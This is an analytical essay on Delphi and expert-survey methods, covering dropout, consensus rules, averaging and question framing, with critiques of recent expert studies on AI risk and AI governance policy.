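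In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright found that the less accurate panellists changed their answers more, which moved the average in the right direction. This may depend on panellists having some idea of how much they know. If the most confident panellists keep their answers and their confidence is misplaced, the average will move the wrong way. The evidence is mixed on whether confident people change their answers less.

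The same experiment compared three kinds of second round. One group received no feedback, another saw the group's means and medians, and a third saw other people's reasons but no averages. The group that saw reasons improved the most. Its members were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the correct answer. The other two groups made larger changes, but these didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate. An earlier experiment also found that averages with reasons could lead to better judgements than averages alone.

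In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) found that people changed more of their answers when the organisers supplied a relevant fact. Collecting reasons only from people with extreme answers, as organisers are usually advised to do, may waste information, because two people can give the same date for different reasons. Rowe and Wright therefore tentatively recommend asking everyone for their reasons.

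### Sackman's critique

The most hostile assessment of the method came from RAND itself. After examining about 150 Delphi studies, Sackman recommended in 1974 that governments and companies stop using the conventional form until experiments had established its value. Sackman's main objection was that showing people the group's median in effect tells them the "correct" answer. Anyone who holds out also faces another tedious round of the same questions.

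Sackman compared this to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people sat in a dark room and watched a fixed point of light. With nothing around it for reference, the light seems to move. People who judged the movement alone gave different estimates, but when they heard one another's answers they soon converged, even though the light wasn't moving.

Norman Dalkey, one of the method's inventors, had reported that showing panellists only the medians produced as much agreement as showing them medians with reasons. Sackman used this as evidence that panellists were conforming and not learning from one another's arguments. Dalkey's finding and the 1996 experiment together make a strong case against numbers-only feedback. The case against studies that share reasons is weaker, because people who saw reasons changed their answers less and improved more.

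Gordon and Helmer had already answered part of this objection. They argued that in principle an unusual forecast is rejected only if its author can't justify it to the rest of the panel, but conceded that they hadn't pressed dissenters for reasons often enough. They also thought an anonymous summary puts less pressure on people to conform than a room full of colleagues does. That seems likely, though a study can compare the two only if its ordinary groups resemble real ones.

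Sackman also objected to vague questions and hasty answers. As a panellist in a study of home communication services, Sackman answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the director not to place any confidence in such answers. This is a fair criticism of long questionnaires, but organisers can ask fewer questions, as LEAP does.

Sackman acknowledged that his report didn't systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, and that it suggested but didn't prove that most Delphi results were unreliable. An organisation that has to act on expert opinion must gather it somehow, and Sackman's evidence doesn't show that an ordinary committee would do better than Delphi.

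### Agreement through drop-out

A panel can also move towards agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 13 of 20 panellists, or 65%, support a proposal, and four of the opponents then leave the study. If everyone who remains votes as before in the next round, support rises to 13 out of 16, or 81%. In a study that counts 80% as consensus, the proposal would now pass.

Organisers can detect this by recalculating the first-round result using only the people who finished. In the example, support among those 16 was already 81% in the first round, so the whole increase came from people leaving. Publishing only the percentage for each round would hide this.

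Some panellists tend to drop out after each round, but Rowe and Wright say it isn't clear whether those who leave are the least knowledgeable or just the busiest. In Gattrell and colleagues' study, 72 people joined the panel, and 58, 54 and 51 completed the three rounds. An item that barely passed in the last round would have had 41 of 51 votes, or 80%. If all 21 missing panellists had opposed it, support would have been only 57%. They probably wouldn't all have opposed it, but a result can depend heavily on the people who left.

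Replacing people who leave a panel can make its answers hard to compare between rounds. Gordon and Helmer added new members after the first round, and the population panel changed so much that they thought comparing its first and last answers would mean little.

### Who writes the list

The organisers decide which items the panel sees, and their choices can make agreement look stronger than it was. In the 1964 study, the science panel agreed on ten of the 49 items after the second round. Gordon and Helmer pursued 17 of the rest and dropped the other 22. They admitted that they couldn't guess whether the panel would have converged on the dropped items. The typical narrowing to five-eighths therefore describes only the items they kept.

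A ready-made list gives organisers even more influence, because panellists may agree on every item while thinking that the most important one is missing. Gattrell and colleagues started with 56 items, drawn mostly from a review of earlier research, and their steering committee voted on them before the panel did. Panellists could suggest additions in the first round, but the committee made the final decisions. The advantage of starting with a list is that a careful review can find issues panellists wouldn't think of. An open first round may miss these, and researchers have hardly studied which approach works better. If organisers publish the original list along with every addition and deletion, readers can at least see what the panel had to choose from.

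### What reporting guidelines ask for

Many published studies leave out the information readers need to check for these problems. Gattrell and colleagues list common omissions: how the organisers chose the panel, who the panellists were, what counted as consensus, how many people responded in each round, how the organisers protected anonymity, and what feedback they gave. The ACCORD checklist is meant to fix this. It has 35 items, 21 of them on methods. It applies to every kind of consensus study in health research, but it covers only reporting, not study design.

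An older guideline, *Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care*, recommends that researchers justify their use of the method, define consensus in advance where possible, and report the results of each round.

Delphi studies on AI governance mostly fall outside the scope of these guidelines. Gattrell and colleagues say ACCORD isn't intended for fields outside health, such as the social sciences, although the companion paper, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, suggests researchers in related fields may find it useful. Reporting how many people left after each round isn't specific to medicine. The manual by Khodyakov and colleagues is meant for any discipline and includes a tool for judging the quality of published Delphi studies.

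## Delphi studies on AI risk and governance

Most Delphi studies on AI concern its use in one field, such as healthcare, car manufacturing or education. Güneş and Kaban (2025), for example, covered the ethics of AI research in universities. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) found very few Delphi studies on how to govern AI, and ran one themselves with 29 European specialists. Saeri and colleagues ran a much larger study of AI risks, in which experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. This main finding depends heavily on how the team chose the experts and defined a catastrophe.

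### How the 272 experts joined

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, a think tank or a government agency, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees and authors, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two methods led to 826 invitations and 163 participants, a response rate of 20%. The team also recruited through an online self-nomination form and professional networks. The other 109 experts, 40% of the panel, presumably joined through these two routes, for which a response rate can't be calculated.

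The 20% response rate is slightly better than ESPAI's 15% in 2023, but the entry rule probably matters more. Almost everyone on the panel (269 of 272) had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who think the risks are exaggerated seldom choose that career, so the panel can represent specialists in AI risk but not AI experts in general. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who nominate themselves for the survey may be more worried than other experts.

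The panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nine worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 co-authors, though only the five members of the core team designed the study and analysed the data. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design.

The three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%), a good result for a long questionnaire. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) reports that dropout has exceeded 90% in some Delphi studies.

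### Spreading 100 points over five levels of harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert might give 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 40 to substantial, 30 to severe and 10 to catastrophic, which means a 10% probability of catastrophe. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and averaging them, weighted by points, gives an expected severity of 3.25. The published figures are the average probability of catastrophe and the average expected severity across experts.

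The experts did this twice for each risk, once under each of two scenarios. The headline figure comes from the "business as usual" scenario, with no further safeguards. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, on average about eight of the 24. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency. The 18 of 24 figure therefore combines answers from 24 overlapping groups, most of which included fewer than half of the 272 experts. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

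| Risk | Experts in the field | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

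"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the use of AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

The order of the five most severe risks means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. False information is one of these five, but its interval extends below 10%, so it might not belong among the 18. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

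With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while inequality and power centralization were each at 11%. Competitive dynamics fell the most, to 7%. The result for environmental harm is the least reliable because only 34 people claimed expertise in it.

Saeri and colleagues also report that all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. But one of these risks is AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. The severity scale had no category for harm to an AI, so experts were told to adapt the human rights category. Many found this confusing, and Saeri and colleagues advise against treating the AI welfare ratings as a judgement of how much the risk matters.

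The effect of the mitigations is hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid steering experts towards particular numbers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. Each expert also rated both scenarios, and some may have just lowered their first estimate by a few points to get the second. One panellist noticed that their estimates had moved by about five percentage points, and wondered how much bias there was in choosing such a round number.

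### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Its top level included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, power cuts across several countries, a "total surveillance state" and the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

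The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Six experts who tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud found this too low, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, but the level below still ended at $10 billion. One panellist asked which level to choose for losses between the two amounts.

Even the higher threshold may have been too low for what people normally call a catastrophe. Losses of $100 billion over five years are $20 billion a year, and written comments on cyberattacks and on fraud put the damage above that already, so they describe the present more than they forecast a disaster. Another panellist pointed out that losses would reach $100 billion if a million software engineers on $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The published comments are only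 a selection, so they don't show how many experts reasoned like this.

A few high estimates can also pull up a mean. Suppose 30 of 34 experts give a risk a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other four give it 60%. The mean is 11.5%, so the risk would count among the 18, although the median is only 5%. Something similar may have happened here, since Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was. Medians for each risk would show whether the typical expert in each field was above 10%.

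Readers may be tempted to add the risks together. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against this. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 0.85$$

But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same events accounted for all the risks, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The experts didn't estimate the overall chance, so the study can't narrow this range.

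In the press release, the project's director, Neil Thompson, compares the results with nuclear power and aviation, where people would treat risks of this size as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument, citing two American guidelines on dam safety. The comparison is fair for a 10% chance of a million deaths, but much weaker for a category that a few bad years of online fraud could satisfy.

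### Comparison with forecasters

Forecasts in the XPT were much lower. Its threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues put the estimates from such tournaments at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Their own panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is about 60 times the top of that range.

Most of this gap probably comes from the definition. For LEAP's much lower threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, its panel gave a median of 62% by 2050. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 18% over five years, close to what the 272 experts gave some single risks. The 272 experts still look more pessimistic than LEAP's panel, because LEAP's figure covers all kinds of AI-driven events combined and requires far fewer deaths. However, LEAP asked about a single event, while the 272 experts could add up losses over five years and count harms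 such as loss of privacy.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over forecasters because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They accept that specialists may give less accurate probabilities and may be especially worried about their own subject. Their reason for choosing specialists supports using the panel to rank risks more than the headline result, which is about probabilities.

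The ranking also has a weakness, because different people rated different risks. If specialists in misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) tend to give higher numbers than specialists in discrimination, misalignment will look more severe than discrimination even if the two groups would agree after discussing both risks. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because all 272 experts answered it.

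Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among the top concerns, at 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Even the leading risk received only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks but not the five top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and dangerous capabilities were in the top five on both measures, so their high ranking is the most reliable part of the results.

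### Whether the rounds changed anyone's mind

The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's ratings and could read other people's written reasons. This kind of feedback did best in Rowe and Wright's experiment, so the study had a reasonable chance of improving on a single survey.

It is hard to tell how far the ratings moved between rounds, because Saeri and colleagues give no figures for this in the paper or its 14 supplementary files. They have published the data, so others could calculate it. They also quote panellists who changed their ratings. One had thought schools and universities were minimally vulnerable to groups of interacting AI systems, but moved to "highly vulnerable" after reading other comments. Another raised their scores for competitive dynamics. Others kept their ratings, including one who wrote of false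 information, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Saeri and colleagues selected these comments for clarity and variety, so counting them wouldn't show how common each reaction was.

To save time, the later questionnaires came with each panellist's previous answers filled in. This may have helped keep 79% of the panel to the end, but it also made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option. If the ratings turn out to have changed little, that could be because experts were confident in them or because they didn't want to go through them again.

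### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel also rated seven groups, such as AI developers, governments and users, on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. On scales from 1 to 5, AI users and other affected people had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the other affected people mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility, as did the group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. Companies that supply data and computing power were among the least vulnerable.

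Saeri and colleagues point out that this split is common. Passengers are the most vulnerable to plane crashes, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Saeri and colleagues think AI differs because aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules to make the responsible people act, whereas similar rules for AI are new or don't exist.

Experts agreed most about the extremes. They reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", and in 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". (The paper and its supplement define consensus in slightly different ways, so it isn't certain which rule produced these figures.)

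Some of the disagreement about responsibility arises because Saeri and colleagues asked for a single rating but defined responsibility as a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. One panellist called regulators "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, arguing that blaming them would be like holding judges responsible for crimes. Another thought regulators were even more responsible than companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. These two may agree entirely about what regulators should do, and separate ratings for duty, ability and blame would have shown whether they did.

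Other researchers have already used the panel's ratings. The experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, compared the sector ratings with 684 federal documents on AI, including proposed laws. For each risk and sector, they calculated

$$\text{gap}=\frac{v-1}{4}-s$$

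where $v$ is the panel's vulnerability rating and $s$ is the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate a sector at 4 and a quarter of the documents mention it, the gap is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. Finance and healthcare received less attention than public administration and national security, despite their high vulnerability ratings.

The two halves of this formula measure different things, and there is no standard for what share of documents should correspond to a rating of 4. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and use the results only to rank sectors. Their collection also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. This could make banks and hospitals look less protected than they are, because both must follow many rules that predate concerns about AI. The ranking is a reasonable guide to where to look for gaps in the law,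 but it doesn't prove that those gaps exist.

### A Policy Delphi on European rules

In April 2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions to take part in their Policy Delphi. The first round had 22 respondents and the second, which opened in late May, had 19. Only 12 people took part in both rounds, and seven of the second-round respondents were new.

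In the first round, respondents rated how desirable and how probable various developments were, on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for EU citizens to take part, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source AI at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
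| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The EU AI Act's risk-based approach stays suitable as AI improves | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe safety restrictions on ever larger AI models | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU regulation drives companies and skilled workers abroad | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The expert panel surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues gave all six developments it wanted higher average scores for desirability than for probability. The paper describes a "desirability-probability gap", in which experts thought the policies they most wanted were the least likely. The averages don't fully support this, because the panel rated severe restrictions on AI models as both the least likely and the least desirable of the six. The six probability scores also differ by only about half a point and are all close to 3, the neutral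 answer. The panel seems to have been unsure about nearly everything it wanted, rather than especially pessimistic about its favourites.

The two scales also have no common unit, so the difference between a 4 for desirability and a 3 for probability has no clear meaning. Asking about both is still useful, because a single question about support would not have shown that people who strongly favour citizen panels don't particularly expect to see them.

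The results for citizen participation also show how much the form of a question can matter. It scored 4.14 for desirability but came last when respondents ranked five priorities for AI governance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that respondents may have doubted it was feasible. But the average ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14, and with about 20 respondents, differences that small may be due to chance. Several respondents had found the ranking questions hard to answer, and the second round left those questions out.

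In the second round, respondents rated the importance of various ways to keep EU rules on AI up to date. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first, with an average of 4.44 out of 5. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision before they have to comply fully with the law, came last with 3.39. About 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself, but only one of the 19 respondents worked in industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may have increased support for regulation. They think it matters less for the result on enforcement, since companies also want legal certainty.

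### Whether the European study is still a Delphi

The European study fits part of Rowe and Wright's definition, since the panellists didn't know who else was taking part and there were two rounds. But the second questionnaire had different questions and included only general findings from the first. The panellists never saw the group's detailed ratings or had a chance to revise their own.

Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge this break with normal practice. They say the first round produced too much material to send back in full, and they wanted the second round to explore specific policies. They let new people join to widen the range of views, and newcomers couldn't have revised answers they had never given. They also argue that a Policy Delphi is meant to gather diverse views rather than reach agreement. They found no systematic differences between new and returning respondents, but with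 groups of only seven and 12 people, they could have detected only very large ones.

A Policy Delphi aims to map disagreement, which is a good reason not to push a panel towards agreement. It is a weaker reason for not showing panellists one another's arguments, because the map is more useful if each side has had a chance to answer the other. The study is probably best read as two linked surveys. Calling it a Delphi doesn't affect its findings about what these 29 people thought in 2024, but the name suggests that their opinions had been through a round of criticism, which they had not.

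Another expert panel viewed one of the same ideas differently. Ojanen and colleagues report that citizens' juries and formal regulation were among the least popular measures in a 2023 Delphi study on AI and human rights by Stahl and colleagues. The two studies asked different questions, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that either panel represents experts in general.

### Delphi studies with help from AI

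Large Delphi studies take months and produce more text than most panellists will read. Saeri and colleagues dealt with this partly by using a language model to summarize the comments on each risk, and placed each summary above the comments. At least one panellist replied to a sentence in a summary about whether AI systems can have goals of their own. The summaries therefore had some influence on which arguments panellists answered, although panellists could check them against the original comments.

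*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* builds AI assistance into the method. AI does much of the combining of material, while a small panel of senior experts interprets it and explains the conditions under which their advice applies. Fewer people have to stay until the end of the study, but the result depends more on which experts are chosen.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace the human panel with language models playing different experts, who exchange reasons and revise their estimates over several rounds. This is much cheaper, and researchers can rerun the exercise when the evidence changes or remove a piece of information to see how much it affected the estimates. Saeri and colleagues would have needed several more months of their experts' time to do the same. A simulated panel can estimate a risk, but it can't show what human experts believe about it, which is what the 272-expert study set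 out to measure.

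## How consensus is calculated and reported

Delphi studies usually report which questions their panels agreed on, but researchers have no shared rule for what counts as agreement. In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. About 98 of them set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. The most common rule required a minimum percentage of the panel to agree, and the median minimum was 75%. A team that hasn't set its rule in advance can choose a convenient one after seeing the answers.

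### One set of answers under five rules

Suppose 20 experts rate the importance of a policy from 1 to 5. Two give it a 2, five a 3, seven a 4 and six a 5, so the median is 4.

| Rule for consensus | Result | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60% choose 4 or 5 | 65% | Yes, but "low" |
| At least 80% choose 4 or 5 | 65% | No |
| At least 90% are within one point of the median | 90% | Yes |
| Over 60% choose the median itself | 35% | No |
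| The interquartile range is at most 1 | 2 | No |

The middle half of the answers here runs from 3 to 5. If two experts lowered their ratings from 5 to 4, the interquartile range would shrink to 1 and the last result would change to "yes", while the first three would stay the same.

Ojanen and colleagues combined ratings of 4 and 5 (or 1 and 2) and called the consensus low above 60%, medium above 70% and high above 80%. A few respondents can change the label. With 22 respondents, 14 in agreement counted as low consensus and 18 as high. Gattrell and colleagues used the 80% threshold for their reporting checklist.

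Saeri and colleagues give three versions of their consensus rule. In their charts, consensus means that at least 90% of the answers are within one point of the median. The version in their methods section also requires more than 60% of the answers to be at the median, while the version in a supplementary file requires more than 50%. The 20 experts' answers would meet only the first version. Saeri and colleagues explain in the supplementary file that a panel split evenly across three neighbouring points shouldn't count as consensus, but it would under the rule used in the charts. They also considered rules based on the interquartile range, but rejected them as harder for readers to interpret.

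Counting the 4s and 5s shows how many experts support something, while the other rules show how close together the answers are. If all 20 experts gave the policy a 3, the last three rules would show perfect agreement, even though no expert had called the policy important. If a study publishes the count for each answer, readers can apply whichever rule they need.

### Agreement at the ends of the scale

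The 272 experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Clear cases may well be easier to judge, but some of this difference would appear even if experts disagreed equally about every case, because ratings cannot go past the end of the scale.

In another hypothetical panel of 20 experts, eight hold the typical view, four would answer one point higher and two would answer two points higher, with the same numbers one and two points lower. If the typical view is 3, the counts from 1 to 5 are 2, 4, 8, 4 and 2. Only 80% of the answers are within one point of the median, so there is no consensus. If the typical view is 5, the six experts who would have answered higher also answer 5, and the counts become 0, 0, 2, 4 and 14. Now 90% of the answers are within one point of the median and 70% are on it,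 so the panel passes all three versions of the rule. The experts disagree as much as before, but some of the disagreement is hidden because the scale stops at 5.

Using medians adds to the effect. A median of 5 requires at least half the panel to choose 5, but a median of 3 can come from a panel split evenly between 1 and 5. Some of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings may therefore result from disagreement, with hardly any experts considering the case moderate.

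Such effects could produce a gap of 67 percentage points because a consensus rule is all or nothing, so a small change in the answers can move many cases across the threshold at once. The agreement at the top of the scale is still real in one sense, since experts who would have gone above 5 do agree that the group is extremely vulnerable. The comparison with the middle is much weaker evidence. The ratings are public, so researchers could check how many of the "moderate" cases come from split panels and how many from ratings clustered around 3.

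Saeri and colleagues didn't apply any consensus rule to the probabilities of catastrophe, because rules designed for single ratings don't suit points spread over several levels of harm. It would therefore be a mistake to describe the finding about 18 of 24 risks as a consensus.

### Choosing an average

The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of consensus rule. Suppose ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%. The median is 3.5%, but the mean is 10.5%, and about three-quarters of the mean comes from the two highest forecasts.

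A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. For $n$ forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the combined odds are

$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

and the combined probability is $o/(1+o)$. For the ten forecasts this gives 3.2%. The table shows how each average responds when one expert becomes more extreme.

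| Average | Original forecasts | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest rises from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mean | 10.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

The mean barely changes when a forecaster's answer drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, whereas the geometric mean of odds falls by half. This sensitivity can help if the forecaster has good reasons for such a small number. But the experiment with odds and percentages suggested that many people can't tell very small probabilities apart, in which case the method gives a lot of weight to what is almost a guess. The method also fails if anyone answers exactly zero, because the combined odds then become zero.

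Answers in the XPT varied far more than these ten. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding zeros. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. Converting all participants' answers into a risk per year and leaving out the seven zeros gives a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055%. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean of odds, although both summarize the same forecasts.

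The median best describes a typical respondent. The mean makes more sense for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants to know the overall risk, because a one-in-ten chance that the most worried expert is right matters a great deal. Neither shows the spread, so a report should also give the range of the middle half of answers. Comparing a mean from one study with a median from another can be misleading. On ESPAI's main extinction question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so such a comparison could show a threefold difference between two groups with identical opinions.

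### Agreeing with every item on a list

Surveys on AI policy often list proposals and ask whether people agree with each one. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave experts 50 statements about what "AGI labs", such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do. They invited 92 people, and 51 (55%) responded. They chose sectors first, then organisations, then people within them, and acknowledge that the list probably favoured experts they already knew. Of the respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, though people could name more than one sector. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind.

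Seven statements each had the agreement of 98% of respondents (50 of 51). These included testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release and hiring outside auditors. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The lowest-rated statement, on notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model, still scored slightly above neutral.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. One statement was that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", which hardly anyone would oppose. Another was that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which people can accept whether they think current models already qualify or that no model will for decades. The statements also didn't specify a date, so respondents could have been thinking of the present or of the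 period shortly before AGI. Schuett and colleagues call the broad agreement "a feature, not a bug", because it shows which practices are worth working out in detail. That is a reasonable use of the results, but agreement with such broad statements is weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

Every statement was also worded as something labs should do, so a general tendency to agree would have pushed all the results in the same direction. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes and rated about 45 statements each, which leaves at most 15 seconds per statement, less than the 19 seconds Sackman considered too hasty to deserve any confidence.

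Lab employees agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 compared with 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. This may be partly because many of the statements described things the labs already did or planned to do. Schuett and colleagues suggest instead that people closer to the technology support the practices more strongly. Respondents were not asked for their reasons, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

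Agreement on each item also doesn't guarantee agreement on the whole list. Each of the seven top statements had at most one respondent who didn't agree with it, so at least 44 of the 51 respondents must have agreed with all seven. But across the whole survey, about 15% of the ratings were something other than agreement, or nearly seven per person, so it is possible that nobody agreed with all 50 statements.

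Trade-offs are a bigger problem. Respondents could approve every practice without giving anything up, but labs have limited resources. Suppose all 51 experts support three practices, but a lab has the staff and time for only one. If each expert must choose one and 17 choose each, support for every practice falls from 100% to 33%. Practices can also conflict. The survey included statements in favour of letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before its release and of protecting models from industrial espionage, but the first makes the second harder. Perhaps for this reason, inter-lab scrutiny was one of the least popular ideas.

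### Making people choose

Researchers can reveal trade-offs by asking people to rank proposals or choose a limited number of them. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate how well each of 27 safety measures would reduce four kinds of risk, and then to pick the ten measures that would work best in combination.

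Experts rated most measures highly. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents would be effective. The differences between measures were clearer when experts each chose ten. Outside audits before release stayed near the top, and almost two-thirds of experts chose them. Giving vetted researchers access to models ranked lower than it had in the ratings, while banning high-stakes uses ranked higher.

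Rating measures separately can't show whether experts think one measure changes the value of another. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts think a ban works better alongside other measures. Researcher access, on the other hand, may add less once a lab has to hire outside auditors, so an expert could rate both access and audits highly and still choose only one.

Each expert picked ten of 27 measures, so random choices would have put each measure on about 37% of lists. Uuk and colleagues highlight three measures that more than 40% of experts selected, but 40% is hardly better than chance. They also told experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that a competent regulator would oversee it. This kept the focus on effectiveness, but it left out most of the constraints that force governments to choose between measures.

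Full rankings have a different weakness, because they make people order items they see as equal. Respondents to the European study by Ojanen and colleagues complained that they considered many options equal. Saeri and colleagues avoided the problem by asking experts for up to three top concerns, in no particular order. People who tested the questionnaire had found it artificial to rank anything beyond the first few, and the lower places in such a ranking are mostly noise.

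Conjoint experiments offer another solution. Researchers show people pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, then estimate how much each feature affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one such experiment, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 members of the public in seven countries. Each proposal for regulating AI prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

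Even the less popular features scored above the midpoint in the ratings. When people chose between proposals, they cared most about safety. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% versus 44%), a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. This is a clear preference on average, but far from a consensus. The preference was weaker in some countries, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

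### Finding the source of a disagreement

Experts who give similar forecasts may disagree about the reasons. Conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, can reveal this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. They asked for overall forecasts of the American economy, the probability of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and economic forecasts for each scenario.

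The overall forecasts were close together, with the median respondent in every group expecting the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts. Under rapid AI progress, however, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. Their answers for this scenario varied much more, so the narrow range of overall forecasts concealed a lot of uncertainty about what very capable AI would do.

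A forecaster's overall expectation should be the average of their forecasts for the scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

$$y_i=\sum_s p_{is}\,y_{is}$$

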